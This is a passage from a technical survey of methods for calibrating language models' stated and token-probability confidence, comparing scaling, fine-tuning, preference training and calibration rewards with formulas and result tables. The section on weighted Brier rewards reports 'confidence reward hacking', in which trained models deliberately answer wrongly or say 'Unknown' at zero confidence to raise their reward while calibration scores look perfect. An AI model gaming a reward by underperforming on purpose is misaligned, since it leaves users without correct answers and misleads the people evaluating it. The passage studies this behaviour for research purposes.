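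Temperature scaling may barely lower expected calibration error (ECE). When Tian and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's judgment of its own answers from samples, ECE on SciQ was 0.312 before scaling and 0.309 after. Many of the sampled values were probably exactly 0% or 100%, which scaling cannot change.

### Access, labels, cost and effect

| Method | Access | Labels | Extra cost | Effect on ECE | Effect on AUROC |
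|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | Option scores or a stated confidence | Graded answers from the same task | Almost none | Often large fall on the same task; can rise on another | None for a stated confidence; can change with several options |
| Temperature from the base model | Scores from both models | None | Running the base model | Fell in the reported tests, sometimes only slightly | Can change with several options |
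| Adaptive temperature | Weights and hidden states | Example responses, no grading | Training and running one layer | Fell in all nine reported tests | Can change; not reported |
| Temperature fitted with fine-tuning | Weights | Example responses | Fine-tuning; possible loss of accuracy | Fell for four models on a new task | Can change; not reported |
| Platt scaling | Any confidence number | About 50 to 200 graded answers | Almost none | Usually large fall on the same task | None if the slope is positive |
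| Isotonic regression | Any confidence number | About 50 to 200 graded answers | Almost none | Similar to Platt scaling | Can change through ties |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | None | A few more tokens | Better or worse than token probabilities, depending on the model | Better or worse, depending on the model |
| Self-judgment | Next-token probabilities | None, though worked examples help | One more pass | Often better than answer tokens, but not for every model | Can change, since it is a new signal |

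## Correcting confidence through fine-tuning and preference training

Fitting a temperature or a Platt curve makes a model's confidence more accurate but usually does little to help separate right answers from wrong ones. Retraining changes the model itself, so it can improve both, but it takes more compute and can make the model's answers less accurate.

### Reward models that favor high confidence

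In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined whether the reward models used in RLHF contribute to overconfidence. They took responses from RewardBench, a test set in which each prompt has a preferred ("chosen") response and a rejected one. They made two copies of each response and added a line stating a confidence score, a random number from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, for both chosen and rejected responses.

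This preference is reasonable for a good response but looks like a bias for a rejected one. However, people also reject responses for their length or tone, so some rejected responses are factually correct.

One of the paper's control experiments shows that the bias can affect training. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with ordinary PPO, without asking for confidence. In a second run, they used the same reward model but asked for confidence in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this calculation, average confidence on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, was 93% after SFT, 94% after ordinary PPO and almost 100% after the second run. On GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems, which it answered without written reasoning, the model from the second run was also almost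 100% confident but only 10% accurate.

Ordinary PPO had a much smaller effect. The paper says it made ECE worse than SFT did, but when Llama answered directly, ECE fell on four of the six test sets. Confidence rose slightly on those four, and accuracy rose more.

### Repairing the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. PPO-M changes the reward model:

1. Collect pairs of responses that differ clearly in quality, about 2,500 from each of 12 datasets.
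2. Make a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each response.
3. Fine-tune an existing reward model to score the high-confidence copy higher if the response was chosen, and the low-confidence copy higher if it was rejected.
4. Run PPO with this reward model, asking for confidence in a quarter of the single-turn prompts.

With $R$ for the reward, $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses, and $h$ and $l$ for high and low confidence, the loss in step 3 is

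$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

PPO-C keeps the original reward model and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence line and scores the bare answer, which gives $\hat r$. It also keeps a running average $\Delta$ of these scores. If $s$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the model receives

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

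Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.4 with a confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores −1 gets −2.6 and 0.6 at the same confidences. The reward is therefore higher when the model states high confidence in above-average answers and low confidence in below-average ones.

PPO-C and PPO-M push confidence in the right direction but don't make it calibrated. PPO-C's reward is not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the reported confidence $s$, so the best report is always 0 or 1. If an answer has a 60% chance of scoring 3 and a 40% chance of scoring −1, the model's average reward is 1.48 for reporting 0.6 and 1.8 for reporting 1. PPO-M's loss only ranks high confidence against low and doesn't set how high confidence should be.

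At zero confidence, the formula reduces to $r = \Delta$, so even a terrible answer gets an average reward. The model probably stayed away from these extremes because training was short, with one pass over 20,480 prompts, and because PPO penalizes large changes to the model.

The table gives the ECE of verbalized confidence when the models answered directly:

| Test set | Llama 3 8B: PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C | Mistral 7B: PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
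|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.816 |
| SciQ | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.097 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 | 0.177 | 0.116 | 0.131 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 | 0.334 | 0.245 | 0.268 |
| Object counting | 0.508 | 0.479 | 0.441 | 0.501 | 0.425 | 0.495 |
| Professional subjects in MMLU | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 | 0.430 | 0.372 | 0.369 |

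Both methods lowered ECE in every case and kept accuracy within 2.5 points of ordinary PPO's. They need no graded answers. A single trained model was better calibrated on all six test sets, whereas a Platt curve usually has to be refitted for each task.

The repairs did not help much with identifying wrong answers. Averaged over the six datasets, Llama's AUROC was 0.545 with PPO, 0.556 with PPO-M and 0.542 with PPO-C, all close to chance. Mistral had a very low ECE of 0.011 on SciQ, but its AUROC was 0.509 and its accuracy 89%, so it did little better than reporting 89% confidence for every answer. On GSM8K, Llama was still about 91% confident after PPO-C, although its accuracy was 10%. The repairs mostly lowered confidence on all questions, which was enough to correct overconfidence on easy questions but left the models far too confident on hard ones.

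Leng and colleagues got better results by adding PPO-M's confidence terms to the DPO loss, which they tested on a Mistral 7B model that had already been through DPO. When the model reasoned step by step, its average AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.657, and its ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.418 to 0.189. Part of this gain came from the extra training itself, since further training with ordinary DPO on the same pairs gave an average AUROC of 0.609 and an ECE of 0.346. When the model answered directly, its calibration on SciQ got slightly worse, with ECE rising from 0.085 to 0.097.

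### Fine-tuning a chat model on graded questions

A developer who has only the finished chat model can fine-tune it on questions with known answers. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, did this with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three had been trained with DPO. The paper presents the fourth, Vicuna-7B, as an RLHF model, but its appendix describes Vicuna as fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is SFT. The results therefore provide little evidence about repairing calibration after RLHF in the strict sense.

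Xiao and colleagues' first method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions to give the right option letter a high probability. They left out an explicit calibration term because adding it made little difference, so CFT is ordinary SFT on these questions.

The second method, regularized CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the question text, which raises accuracy. It does include a calibration term. The algorithm sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top option and computes each bin's accuracy. It then trains the model to move its top probability toward the bin's accuracy while still learning the right answers, and repeats both steps. A weight $\lambda$, set to 1, controls the strength of the calibration term.

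Each cell gives the ECE of the option probabilities on 2,000 test questions from the same three benchmarks, with accuracy in parentheses:

| Model | No correction | One temperature | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 (62%) | 0.113 (62%) | 0.024 (64%) | 0.090 (83%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 (43%) | 0.060 (43%) | 0.038 (45%) | 0.047 (60%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 (62%) | 0.067 (62%) | 0.054 (66%) | 0.099 (85%) |
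| Mistral-7B | 0.201 (63%) | 0.080 (63%) | 0.065 (65%) | 0.098 (83%) |

CFT had the lowest ECE for every model and slightly raised accuracy. It did little harm to the models' general answers, which GPT-4 chose over the original models' answers between 46% and 62% of the time.

The temperature baseline looks weak, though. Jin and colleagues fitted one temperature on similar questions and brought the same four models below 0.06, about as good as CFT, without retraining.

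On ARC-Challenge, which was not used in training, CFT beat temperature scaling for OLMo-2 and Mistral but not for the other two models. The OLMo-2 ranking reversed when Xiao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 14 bins instead of ten. With ten bins, ECE was 0.023 for CFT and 0.116 for temperature scaling; with 14, it was 0.057 for CFT and 0.027 for temperature scaling. Four more bins should not matter that much with 2,000 questions, so something else may have differed between the two evaluations. The paper reports neither AUROC nor a Brier score, so it is unclear whether CFT made wrong answers easier to find.

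### Does higher accuracy require worse calibration?

RCFT is more accurate than CFT but worse calibrated, which Xiao and colleagues explain as a necessary trade-off. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. A model below it is in the "calibratable" regime and could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where some calibration error is unavoidable.

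The claim about the non-calibratable regime is true by definition, because the threshold is the point above which no model can be perfectly calibrated. The claim matters only if some model can exceed the threshold, and a simple construction suggests that none can.

Suppose that when a model chooses option A, the right answer is A 80% of the time, B 10%, C 6% and D 4%. We can replace the model's probabilities on all these questions with those four numbers, and do the same for the questions on which it chooses B, C or D. The model's choices stay the same, so its accuracy does too, but every probability now matches how often that option is right. (If another option were right more often than the chosen one, switching to it would raise accuracy.) Every model therefore has a perfectly calibrated counterpart that is at least as accurate, so no model can be above the threshold.

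Xiao and colleagues create RCFT's training targets with a similar construction, setting the top probability to the bin's accuracy without changing how the options rank. Their bounds also assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities. Such a model could always give 100% to the right answer, so the threshold is 100% accuracy.

A particular network, trained in a particular way, might still be unable to achieve both high accuracy and good calibration. Xiao and colleagues leave open where the threshold would be for a real architecture, so this has to be tested by experiment. In their own test, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 barely changed ECE for three of the four models (from 0.088 to 0.090 for Llama) but lowered their accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Vicuna's ECE improved from 0.122 to 0.047, while its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. For all four models, ECE was worse at $\lambda = 0.4$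 than at either 0 or 1. When trained with the calibration term alone, the models had an ECE close to zero but were guessing.

These results don't match the steady trade-off between accuracy and calibration that the theory suggests. The calibration term is more likely at fault, because it doesn't depend on which option is right and a model can satisfy it by guessing. Fitting a temperature to the $\lambda = 0$ models would keep their accuracy of 83% to 91% and would probably lower their ECE, but the paper applies temperature scaling only to the original chat models.

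RCFT was 15 to 19 points more accurate than CFT on the benchmarks used for training, but at most 0.2 points more accurate on ARC-Challenge. Overlap between the training and test questions could explain the larger gains, so it is worth checking for.

### A limit on the DPO margin

Huang and colleagues change preference training itself, by limiting how much of the preferred answer's gain over the rejected one counts. With $g(y)$ for an answer's gain since training began, as before, their loss is

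$$-\log\sigma\Big(\min\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,],\;M\big)\Big),\qquad M = 3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the starting model's prediction and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Below the limit $M$, this is ordinary DPO. Above it, the loss is constant, so the pair no longer affects training. The limit is lower when the starting model was less sure: with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, $M$ is 3.8 at zero entropy and 2.85 at an entropy of 3.

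The limit applies to the relative gain multiplied by $\beta$, not to the model's confidence. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a limit of 3.8 still allows the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one to grow by a factor of $e^{38}$. The limit doesn't guarantee that confidence stays reasonable, so the method needs to be tested.

Huang and colleagues ran their ten-pass stress test on Mistral-7B with both losses and counted confident errors, again at 95% or more, on their 22,267 questions. Each cell gives the result for ordinary DPO, then for the limited version:

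| Passes | Confident errors | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 / 1,591 | 47.6% / 47.6% | 0.282 / 0.279 |
| 8 | 2,409 / 1,559 | 43.8% / 47.6% | 0.391 / 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 / 1,480 | 42.9% / 47.6% | 0.410 / 0.363 |

The paper's headline figure, a cut of up to 35.3% in confident errors, comes from the eighth pass, where the new loss is compared with a model damaged by heavy overtraining with ordinary DPO. After one pass, the cut was 2.4% for the chat model and between 2.4% and 10.8% across four starting models. The chat model had 1,615 confident errors before this training began, and even the best result is only 8% lower. The limit prevented further damage but reversed very little of what earlier training had done.

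The limit looks less effective when measured by ECE. The limited version's ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 with no change in accuracy, so its confidence kept growing. If both models were overconfident at every level, their average confidence after ten passes was the same, about 84%, and the 0.047 difference in ECE comes entirely from the 4.7-point difference in accuracy. The limit did reduce extreme confidence. About 13% of the limited model's wrong answers had at least 95% confidence, compared with 17% for ordinary DPO. But the limit may be more useful for keeping accuracy stable.

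### SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data

Xie and colleagues compared SFT, GRPO and DPO directly by training Qwen3-4B with each method for 1,600 steps. The 35,000 training examples came from the training sets of the same benchmarks they used for testing. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, they used the model's judgment of its own answer. The training data also included examples of this self-judgment, with both right and wrong answers.

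For mathematics and trivia, the SFT examples were the model's own correct answers. Training on GSM8K's original solutions lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

| Average over seven tests | Start | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| ECE | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
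| AUROC | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |

ECE fell after SFT, GRPO and DPO, as accuracy rose, although Xie and colleagues conclude that SFT restores calibration while GRPO and DPO degrade it. On the four tasks with fixed labels, GRPO and DPO made the model slightly more confident. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both methods raised average confidence from 99.3% to 99.7%, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose.

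Higher accuracy can't explain the improvement from SFT. On trivia questions without supporting documents, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5%, yet ECE improved from 0.255 to 0.050 and AUROC from 0.829 to 0.908. The gain in AUROC is especially valuable because a Platt curve with a positive slope could not have produced it. A Platt curve fitted to a few hundred graded answers might have achieved much of the reduction in ECE, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

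SFT also made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues had the model do a lookup only when its confidence was below a threshold. Before SFT, most confidences were near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 21.5% to 30.6%. After SFT, a threshold of 0.7 led to lookups on 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from always looking up documents.

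The three training objectives can explain much of the difference. Suppose the model can't tell a group of answers apart and 60% of them are right, and let $q$ be the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether one is correct. SFT minimizes the logarithmic score, whose average is lowest at $q = 0.6$, the calibrated value. In this comparison, GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$.

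The trained model shows this pattern. On the trivia questions, one group of answers was right 44% of the time but had an average confidence of 1%, and another was right 67% of the time but had an average confidence of 96%. This reward causes the result, and a reward that scores the probability itself, like the one in the next section, would have a different optimum.

For DPO, the outcome again depends on $\beta$. A model that starts at even odds would ideally end at odds of $1.5^{1/\beta}$ in favor of "yes". Xie and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, which gives odds of about 3,300 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, a probability of exactly 60%. The DPO data also had a weakness, because the rejected response for mathematics and trivia answers was an empty string. These pairs taught the model to prefer a correct answer to no answer, rather than to a wrong one.

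"SFT calibrates and reinforcement learning does not" is therefore a fair summary of this setup only. The experiment can't show what RLHF does to a well-calibrated model, because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and the rewards didn't use human preferences. The SFT data trained the model to judge its own answers on the tested tasks, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that SFT on general instructions usually made calibration worse. A test of the broader claim would start from a calibrated model, base the reward on human preferences, and measure confidence on tasks absent from training.

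## Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence

Ordinary RLVR gives a correct answer the same reward whatever confidence the model states. Developers can score the stated confidence as well. However, a model can also make its confidence accurate by giving answers that are almost certainly wrong and stating low confidence in them, so the reward has to encourage both correct answers and accurate confidence.

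### Adding a Brier term

Most later work compares itself with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). With $y = 1$ for a right answer, $y = 0$ for a wrong one, and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$y - (q-y)^2$$

The reward for a right answer is 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%, while the reward for a wrong answer is −0.81 at 90% and −0.25 at 50%. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance $p$ of being right. That average is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. An answer with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 and one with a 40% chance averages 0.16, so the model still does best by choosing the answer more likely to be right.

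Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and then states its confidence. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The other training set had 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each cell below gives the result for RLVR, then for RLCR:

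| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model must have stated nearly 100% confidence on almost everything, since its ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is at chance. It is a weak baseline because it had not been trained to state a confidence, but prompting it to write the same analysis as the RLCR model lowered its ECE only to 0.34. The RLCR model used fewer than half as many tokens without the analysis as with it and still had an ECE of 0.09, so the reward matters much more than the prompt.

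Simpler methods came close to RLCR on questions similar to the training data. A second model, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right, had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and a higher AUROC than RLCR on mathematics (0.78 against 0.67). The probabilities of the RLVR model's answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. Platt scaling applied to these probabilities might have matched RLCR there, but the baselines did not include it. RLCR's advantage was clearer on datasets it had not been trained on. After training on HotpotQA, its AUROC on the six other datasets was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for answer probabilities and 0.58 for the second model.

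### When a wrong answer pays better

A developer who wants better calibration might give the Brier term more weight. With weight $k$, an honest answer with chance $p$ of being right earns an average of

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.3$, the expected reward is 0.09 for $k = 1$ but −0.12 for $k = 2$. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, so with $k = 2$ the model does better by answering wrong on purpose. The same holds for every question on which its chance of being correct is below $1 - 1/k$, which is 50% for $k = 2$ and 75% for $k = 4$.

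Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $q$ and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe if

$$\frac{f'(q)}{1-q} = \frac{-g'(q)}{q} \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } q, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

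The first condition means that a model maximizes its average reward by stating its true chance of being right. At that confidence, raising $q$ slightly gains as much on right answers as it loses on wrong ones, on average. If both sides of the condition are positive everywhere, this is the only optimum. Under plain RLVR both sides are zero, so every confidence gets the same average reward. The second condition means that at zero confidence, a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, the same holds at every confidence, so an answer that is more likely to be right never lowers the average reward. With Brier weight $k$, $f(0) = 1-k$ and $g(0) = 0$, so the second condition holds only if $k \le 1$.

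The logarithmic score fails the second condition at any weight, because a right answer given with zero confidence receives an infinite penalty. At weight 1, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, receives an average reward of −0.31.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward and measured the model's accuracy. Their modified HotpotQA removes two paragraphs at random, and questions are hardest when both removed paragraphs contained needed facts.

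| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Correctness and Brier, $k=1$ | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 | 0.312 | 0.398 |
| Correctness and Brier, $k=2$ | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Correctness and log score | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.275 | 0.000 |
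| Brier only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Log score only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With $k = 2$, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA fell by 16% on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones (from 0.21 to 0.10), as the formula predicts. Some hacked models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Calibration measures can't detect this, since a model that is always wrong at zero confidence has perfect ECE and Brier scores. Any report on a confidence reward therefore needs to include accuracy, preferably broken down by question difficulty.

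The formula shows where hacking would increase the reward, but not whether the model will learn to do it during training. With the same $k = 2$, accuracy on BigMath hardly changed, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time, while accuracy on DeepMath collapsed completely. Tan and colleagues do not explain this difference.

The logarithmic score can be usable with a small weight, and at about 0.19 it did not visibly reduce accuracy. This version is safe as long as confidence stays above about 0.5%, which a developer can guarantee by clipping lower values.

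Safe rewards also differ in which errors they penalize most. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. With $k = 1$, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the average reward by 0.04 compared with stating 70%. One of Tan and colleagues' alternatives gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Stating 90% then lowers the average by 0.130 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.047, so this reward favors erring on the low side when a model can't learn the exact value. Other rewards penalize underconfidence more, and rewarding correctness alone is at the overconfident extreme.

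In tests on three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, average confidence mostly followed this order, except in a Qwen3-4B model that often failed to produce validly formatted output. A developer could therefore choose a reward that leans toward underconfidence if confident errors are especially harmful. But even a reward that meets the conditions can train badly. The alternative above lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 0.531 to 0.331, while other safe rewards caused only small changes.

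### Rewards from answering or abstaining

Another way to reward honesty is to let the model decline to answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a scoring rule that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed. The prompt gives a threshold $t$. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer scores −3, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

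This worked poorly when Wu and colleagues drew a random threshold for each training question. The threshold had little effect on the trained Qwen3-4B model, which declined to answer too often even at $t = 0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty. *UCPO*, which also rewards expressions of uncertainty, addresses a related training problem by normalizing the rewards of certain and uncertain responses separately.

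Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence $q$ and treated it as answering whenever $q$ was at least $t$. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for abstaining, and averaged them over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The average is $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for users with every possible tolerance for error, weighted equally. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is a weighted average of such threshold games, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers.

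On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, this reward lowered the smoothed ECE from 0.560 with ordinary PPO to 0.177 and raised AUROC from 0.786 to 0.902. Accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for ordinary PPO. An even simpler signal, the last prediction of PPO's critic, had the lowest calibration error, 0.061. The critic is a second network trained to predict the final reward as the response unfolds, so with a correctness reward, its last prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right.

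Wu and colleagues also tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and concluded that calibration is a transferable skill. AUROC rose from 0.561 before training to 0.704, which supports this to some extent. But the smoothed ECE was still 0.459, whereas always stating zero confidence would have given an ECE of about 0.06, because the model was right only 5.8% of the time. The critic transferred even less well, with an error of 0.665. The 4B model's error was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451, which mostly shows that both were badly overconfident.

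### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR applies one combined reward to the whole response. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this creates a conflict between accuracy and calibration. In an overconfident model, training for accuracy makes right answers more likely. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so average confidence rises when it should fall.

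In their proof, they hold accuracy fixed when they calculate how to reduce the calibration error, but the other part of training changes accuracy. Under Yang, Zhang and colleagues' formula, higher accuracy lowers an overconfident model's ECE if its average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones stays the same. The proof therefore does not show that a trade-off between accuracy and calibration is necessary.

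A better practical argument for separating the rewards is that RLCR makes the signal for good reasoning noisier, because a correct solution can earn anything from 0 to 1 depending on the confidence written after it. Ma, Wen and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. The confidence target combines whether this answer is right with how many of the answers sampled for the same question are right.

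Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 when trained with RLCR. Using the combined reward in DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258, which is the most direct evidence for keeping the rewards separate.

DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it penalizes the absolute distance from the target. Suppose 70% of the answers to a question are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell them apart does best by always stating 0.85, even though only 70% are right, because the average absolute distance is smallest at the more common target. The low measured ECE suggests that this bias was tolerable in these tests, but the reward doesn't guarantee that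 it always will be.

### Supervised preparation before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model states during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from three open models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. If a model states 30% once in a thousand responses and training samples eight responses per question, that value appears about once in 125 questions. The researchers prove that the push toward or away from a confidence value shrinks proportionally as the model states that value less often. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model mostly shifted between a few frequently stated values.

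Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question and check them.
2. Replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the response's own outcome (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, right responses get 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3.
3. Draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
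4. Train on the confidence in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only in correct ones, so that the model does not learn to copy mistakes.

On MinervaMath, a set of university-level problems, this preparation cut DCPO's ECE from 29.05% to 8.83% and raised its AUROC from 0.636 to 0.760. That gain was unusually large for mathematics, as DCPO's ECE fell only from 12.2% to 10.4% over all eight mathematics test sets. The preparation helped more on eight sets of general questions, where it cut ECE from 32.4% to 17.3% for DCPO and from 31.2% to 18.2% for RLCR. ECE and AUROC improved on both groups of tests for all five confidence-training methods that Wang and colleagues tried, and accuracy rose slightly.

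CalibSFT without reinforcement learning had about the same ECE on mathematics as RLCR alone (14.2% against 14.5%), but its accuracy was almost 7 points lower. On general questions, its AUROC was 0.612, below the untrained model's 0.657. The supervised stage corrects the level of confidence, but reinforcement learning seems necessary to better separate right answers from wrong ones on new topics.

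### The same problem in token probabilities

Token-probability confidence has a similar bottleneck when a model reasons before it answers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with GRPO on answering multiple-choice questions and deciding whether a prompt is safe. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples per task, and measured confidence as the probability of the final label. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE for the 8-billion-parameter model, which was not trained on OpenBookQA or XSTest.

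| Test set | Before training | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
| XSTest | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

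SFT gave much better calibration than GRPO on three of the four sets, in line with the comparison by Xie and colleagues. But the SFT models answered directly while the GRPO models reasoned first, so the models differed in more than their training objective.

Before training, between 95% and almost 100% of sampled responses gave the final label a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was right. Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite label, taken from another question. The model switched its answer at least 92% of the time and was again almost certain. The final token therefore mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, and its probability carries little information about whether that conclusion is right. GRPO also has almost no responses with lower confidence to reward.

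The calibration loss acts directly on the final label. It trains the model toward 100% probability on that label when the answer is right and toward equal probability on every option when it is wrong. GRPO trains the rest of the response as before. This method lowered ECE for every model and test set while keeping accuracy close to or above GRPO's, except for a 2.7-point drop for the 4-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA.

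The targets are somewhat too high. If 60% of a group of yes-or-no answers are right, the average target is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is 20 points above their accuracy. At the 8-billion model's accuracy on the two safety tests, the gap is about 6 points, and the measured ECEs were 7.1 and 6.4 points. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from the loss rather than from the model's failure to learn it.

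### A companion model for confidence

Another option is to leave the language model's training unchanged and train a small separate network to predict whether the model's responses are correct. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* with CoCal, which takes the language model's internal activations as input. CoCal learns from the graded responses that ordinary RLVR already produces in large numbers, so it needs no extra data. It trains in about 15 seconds and adds 0.2 milliseconds per response.

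On five sets of mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, CoCal had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.105 and 0.857 for RLCR and 0.139 and 0.831 for DCPO. A companion trained only on the finished model's responses did slightly worse (0.120 and 0.872) and needed 14 hours of extra sampling. Agreement among ten sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as CoCal (AUROC 0.904) but took much more computation per question.

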